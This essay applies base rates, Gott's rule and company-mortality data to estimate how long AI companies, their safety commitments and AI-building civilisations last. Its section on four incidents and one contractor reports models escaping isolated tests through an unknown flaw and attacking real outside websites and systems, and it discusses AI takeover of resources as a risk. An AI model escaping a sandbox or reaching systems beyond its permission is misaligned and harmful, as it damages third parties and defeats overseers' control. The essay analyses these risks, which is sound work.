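People usually survive adolescence, and the risk is supposed to fall afterwards. Suppose a civilisation faces a 1% risk of ending each year for its first century with advanced AI, and a one-in-a-million risk each year after that. About 63% of such civilisations would end within the century, but the rest would last another million years on average, so the mean lifetime would be about 370,000 years. In Garrett's 2024 argument, by contrast, almost no civilisations survive the high-risk period.

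Our own history fits both accounts because we are still at the beginning. We know that human adolescence is temporary because we have seen people grow up. The astronomer in the film has found a civilisation that survived its own dangerous stage, but we have found none, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how long the stage lasts or what share of civilisations survive it.

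## AI companies as a reference class

AI developers, unlike AI-building civilisations, belong to a class with many complete lifetimes to count, that of companies. Before using those lifetimes, we have to specify our question, which might be whether a company will survive, whether its safety commitments will survive, or whether what it builds will end a civilisation.

Whether an AI company survives, whether it keeps its safety commitments and whether civilisation survives its AI are separate questions. A company can go bankrupt and sell its models to a rival. It can drop its safety commitments and make more money than before, or keep every commitment and still build something that kills everyone. Statistics on company failures therefore can't confirm or refute Garrett's thesis that AI usually ends the civilisations that build it.

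### Whether the mediocrity principle applies

The mediocrity principle applies only when we have no evidence that a case is unusual. We know companies' founding dates, accounts, owners, rivals and published policies, and from these we can easily see that a leading AI developer is unlike most businesses.

OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so in late 2026 it is about 11 years old. Gott's rule then gives a 95% confidence range of 0.3 to 430 more years. We can check this range against records of how long companies have lasted.

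### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It measured each company's lifespan from its first to its last report of sales as a listed company. About half of any group of companies disappeared within ten years. The risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age and in every business sector.

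Nearly 7,000 of the companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown, as with the light bulbs still working when the engineer stopped the test. Daepp and colleagues estimated a half-life of about seven years using only the companies that had died. Including the survivors raised the estimate to between 10 and 12 years, depending on the method.

If OpenAI faces a constant risk with a half-life of ten years, its prospects compare with Gott's rule as follows:

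| | Gott's rule | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time left (95% range) | 0.3 to 430 years | 0.4 to 53 years |
| Chance of another 10 years | 52% | 50% |
| Chance of another 50 years | 18% | 3% |
| Chance of another 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |

The two methods give similar results for the next ten years only because OpenAI's age happens to be close to the half-life. Gott's rule gives a two-year-old company a 17% chance of lasting another ten years and a 100-year-old company a 91% chance. The measured risk gives both about a 50% chance.

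Gott's rule may work better for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that, at a constant risk of about 10% a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. But some companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest in the world, began in AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. The risk must therefore fall for at least a few companies as they age, though a study covering 60 years can't show how many.

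OpenAI's 11 years are counted from its founding, whereas Daepp and colleagues start counting when a company is already on the stock market. If the risk is constant, this makes no difference to the forecast, because age is irrelevant. It matters more that listed companies are a select group. Daepp and colleagues found that fewer of them died in their first few years than a constant risk would predict, and suggested that the money raised by selling shares may protect them for a while. *On the Mortality of Companies* instead follows companies from the year they started up, in groups of more than 500,000. Survival fell more steeply among companies tracked from 1947 to 1954 than among those that started after 1994, so the forecast also depends on the period the data come from.

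Companies often disappear from the records without going out of business. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths in Daepp and colleagues' sample, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. If a rival bought an AI developer, the records would show a death even if the same people went on training the same models. None of the nearly 20,000 company deaths in the sample ended civilisation, so their rate doesn't measure the risk of that happening.

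### How long safety commitments last

The largest developers have published rules for testing their models and holding back any that prove too dangerous. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, dates the main ones to 2023 (Anthropic and OpenAI) and 2024 (Google DeepMind). It points out that each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the rules. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review concluded the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

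None of those companies had to close for that to happen, so company lifetimes are no guide to how long commitments last. Gott's rule would give a commitment made in 2023 an even chance of lasting another three years, but we would first have to decide what counts as the same commitment. A policy can keep its title through several revisions but lose its most important promise. Historians have the same difficulty when deciding whether a change of dynasty ends a state.

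Commitments can also depend on one another by design. The AI Downside reports that one company added a clause that allows it to lower its standards if a rival releases a model first. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of lowering their standards this year for reasons of their own. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If the others always follow whichever company moves first, the chance is 27%, because one company's decision is enough to lower the standards of all three.

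### Base rates for an AI catastrophe

No company has ended a civilisation, so we can't count how often it happens. We can instead look for events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI and ask how often they ended in disaster. Forecasters call such a frequency a base rate.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the attempt for AI that exceeds human abilities in general. He collected dozens of estimates in several classes and used them to set starting probabilities for two outcomes: that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and that it takes control of resources that people would otherwise have. For extinction within 50 years, he got these weighted averages:

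| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 0 to 67% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% | Almost 0 to 59% |
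| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0 to 0.5% |
| All classes | 3.8% | 0.03% | |

(His summary prints 0.1% as the highest estimate for AI systems, but his yearly figure implies 0.5%. The geometric mean in that row is the larger of the two because he replaced estimates of zero before calculating it.)

Freitas-Groff chose the weights largely by judgement. He gave most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. He concluded that reasonable starting probabilities run from one in 10,000 to one in six for extinction, and from 5% to 60% for AI's share of control over resources, the latter partly because humans, governments and corporations have all taken control of so much. He stressed that the work was rough and not definitive.

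The arithmetic and geometric means for all classes differ by a factor of more than 100. Suppose one class gives an estimate of 10% and another gives 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, because nearly all of the sum comes from the larger estimate. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.1%. Someone who thinks that one of the classes is right but doesn't know which should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if each class is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but the data don't show which description is correct.

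How broadly the class is defined matters as much. About half of all species of large land animal died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considered all eight living species of great ape, of which only humans have caused extinctions on this scale, which reduces the estimate to 6.25%. If the class includes all 450 or so primate species, the estimate falls to 0.11%.

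The extinct animals are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all died out in one event, the spread of humans. We can learn much more from them about what humans did than about what newly capable species usually do. Within that event, Freitas-Groff found that 62% to 80% of the large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly. Only 11% to 26% did in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. If the comparison with AI holds at all, this difference suggests that a sudden advance would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

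For past inventions, the difficulty is that none has caused human extinction. With $n$ threatening inventions and no extinctions, Freitas-Groff's prior gives the next one a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2n+2}$$

From the same history, Freitas-Groff reports 5% when he groups similar inventions into categories and 0.6% when he counts them one by one. These figures correspond to nine categories and about 81 inventions. Laplace's rule, which starts from a slightly different prior, would give 9% and 1.2%. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the prior largely determines these results.

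Product defects also give a very wide range of probabilities. More than half of car models are recalled at some point, but the chance of dying from recalled meat is about one in five billion. Which figure is more relevant to AI depends on how bad a defect must be to count as a catastrophe, and that is hard to decide without a theory of how AI might go wrong.

### Whether outside comparisons should outweigh evidence about AI

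Psychologists call a forecast based on similar cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case itself the inside view. Freitas-Groff cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

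The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that people use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument instead of engaging with it. Other critics complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that discussion should start from base rates, and that comparing many classes at least shows which ones a given estimate depends on. In his table, for example, the only classes that support an extinction risk above 50% are the effect of humans on large animals and the recall rate for cars, and the recall rate is a poor measure of anything so severe.

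His reply is reasonable, but a large disagreement remains. Suppose some specific evidence about AI, such as an experiment on how models behave when nobody is watching, is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A person who starts at 4% should then move to 29%, while a person who starts at 0.03% should move to only 0.3%. For the second person to reach 29%, the evidence would have to be about 1,400 times as likely, instead of ten.

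Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence. Anyone who starts from that class and then raises the estimate because AI may be more intelligent than people is counting the same evidence twice.

The success of base rates elsewhere gives only limited support for using them to predict human extinction. Kahneman and Lovallo could compare forecasts with results because people finish projects and find out how long they took, but nobody can make that comparison for extinction. Thousands of companies have ended, so I would trust the base rate for company survival over a founder's optimism without needing much theory.

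No case has ended in extinction, so a base rate for extinction mostly reflects the choice of reference class and prior. Evidence about AI itself should therefore count for more.

That evidence is disputed too. In 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk from AI into a chain of steps that readers could estimate separately. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that reviewers who used his framework still reached answers about six orders of magnitude apart. Freitas-Groff's range of one in 10,000 to one in six spans only about three. The comparison is biased in favour of base rates, though, because one person chose all of Freitas-Groff's classes, while several people reviewed Carlsmith's framework.

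In a forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, put it at about 0.4%. Open Philanthropy, a funder that takes AI risk seriously, called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It also awarded Freitas-Groff a second prize in its contest for essays on AI.

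Surviving until 2100 would hardly help to settle whether the specialists or the superforecasters were right, as *toby ord*, a wiki page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. The specialists' figure implies a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' implies 99.6%, so someone who began with no preference between the two would end up only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure. The same page contrasts this with natural plagues, where centuries of records give a base rate of about 25% per century for the kind of outbreak the tournament asked about.

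### Four incidents and one contractor

Accidents at AI companies are far more common than extinctions, so they might seem a better source of base rates. Between late July and mid-September 2026, the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All four had apparently lost control of their models within a few months.

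But all four had used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models for dangerous abilities before release. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quoted Meta's explanation that a mistake in Irregular's set-up had given Meta's model internet access. After Google's disclosure, Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular had confirmed all four cases were part of the same issue. She concluded that the episode is better evidence of how companies manage their suppliers than of what their models can do.

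Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company invented a name for the target of a simulated attack, and that the name turned out to belong to a real website. A few models misidentified the real site as part of the exercise and attacked it. Irregular has an interest in presenting the incidents as one mistake that it has already fixed. Its post describes attacks on one site and a detour to another, whereas Anthropic and Google each reported three affected organisations or systems, so a shared cause doesn't mean that every case was identical. Models from several developers also made the same error about what was real.

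An earlier OpenAI incident had a different cause. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test by exploiting an unknown flaw, then reached systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. The five disclosed incidents therefore had only two causes.

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Hamit. Runs that share a network setting are not independent tests of whether that setting is safe, so a large number of them doesn't remove the problem.

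The formula for effective sample size gives a sense of how little may be left. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between the four developers' incidents, they are worth

$$\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.8} \approx 1.2$$

independent cases. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, they would be worth 2.5. Both correlations are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. It would also differ from question to question. Developers that share a contractor may have accidents together, while the bankruptcy of one may help its rivals to survive by sending them its customers.

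Freitas-Groff's figures show how much independence can matter. He reports that 11% of major AI companies had had a "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national scale. He then calculated a 65% chance of at least one such incident if all the companies' histories were run again independently. Those numbers fit nine companies, one of which had an incident:

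$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9 \approx 0.65$$

If the nine always had incidents together, the chance would be only 11%, but any incident would involve all nine. He calls assuming independence an unrealistic simplification.

### Policies that change together

Companies' safety policies also move together, sometimes towards caution. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls ...* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause in development, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then echoed the call to slow down. Later that month, leading companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of the same two companies separately called for tighter rules, and both pointed to their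 own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models.

The timing doesn't prove that one company copied another, since they may have reacted to the same incidents, public alarm or government. But two companies that respond to one event don't supply two independent judgements about how dangerous AI is, and a pact that several companies sign on one day is closer to one case than to several. If political pressure eased, their commitments might also weaken together. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the pact was "no substitute for hard law".

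### A catastrophe would end every company's record

Companies can go bankrupt separately, but if one developer's AI ended civilisation, every other developer would end too. Adding more companies to the sample therefore provides less evidence about the risk to civilisation than we might expect.

Suppose $k$ developers each have the same independent risk $p$ per year of causing such a catastrophe, and $t$ years pass without one. The probability of that record is $(1-p)^{kt}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives an upper bound on the risk from each developer, with 95% confidence:

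$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/(kt)}$$

For ten developers and five years, the bound is 5.8% a year, which looks much better than the 45% we would get from one developer over the same period. But civilisation is exposed to all ten at once, and its yearly risk is

$$1-(1-p)^k \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/t}$$

After five years, the bound on the risk to civilisation is 45%, however many developers there are.

The average developer's risk can also be a poor guide to the total risk. If nine of ten developers each have a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and the other has a 1% chance, the average is about 0.11%, but civilisation faces a risk of about 1.09% per year, almost all of it from one company. The other nine could halve their risks without much changing how long any of them lasts.
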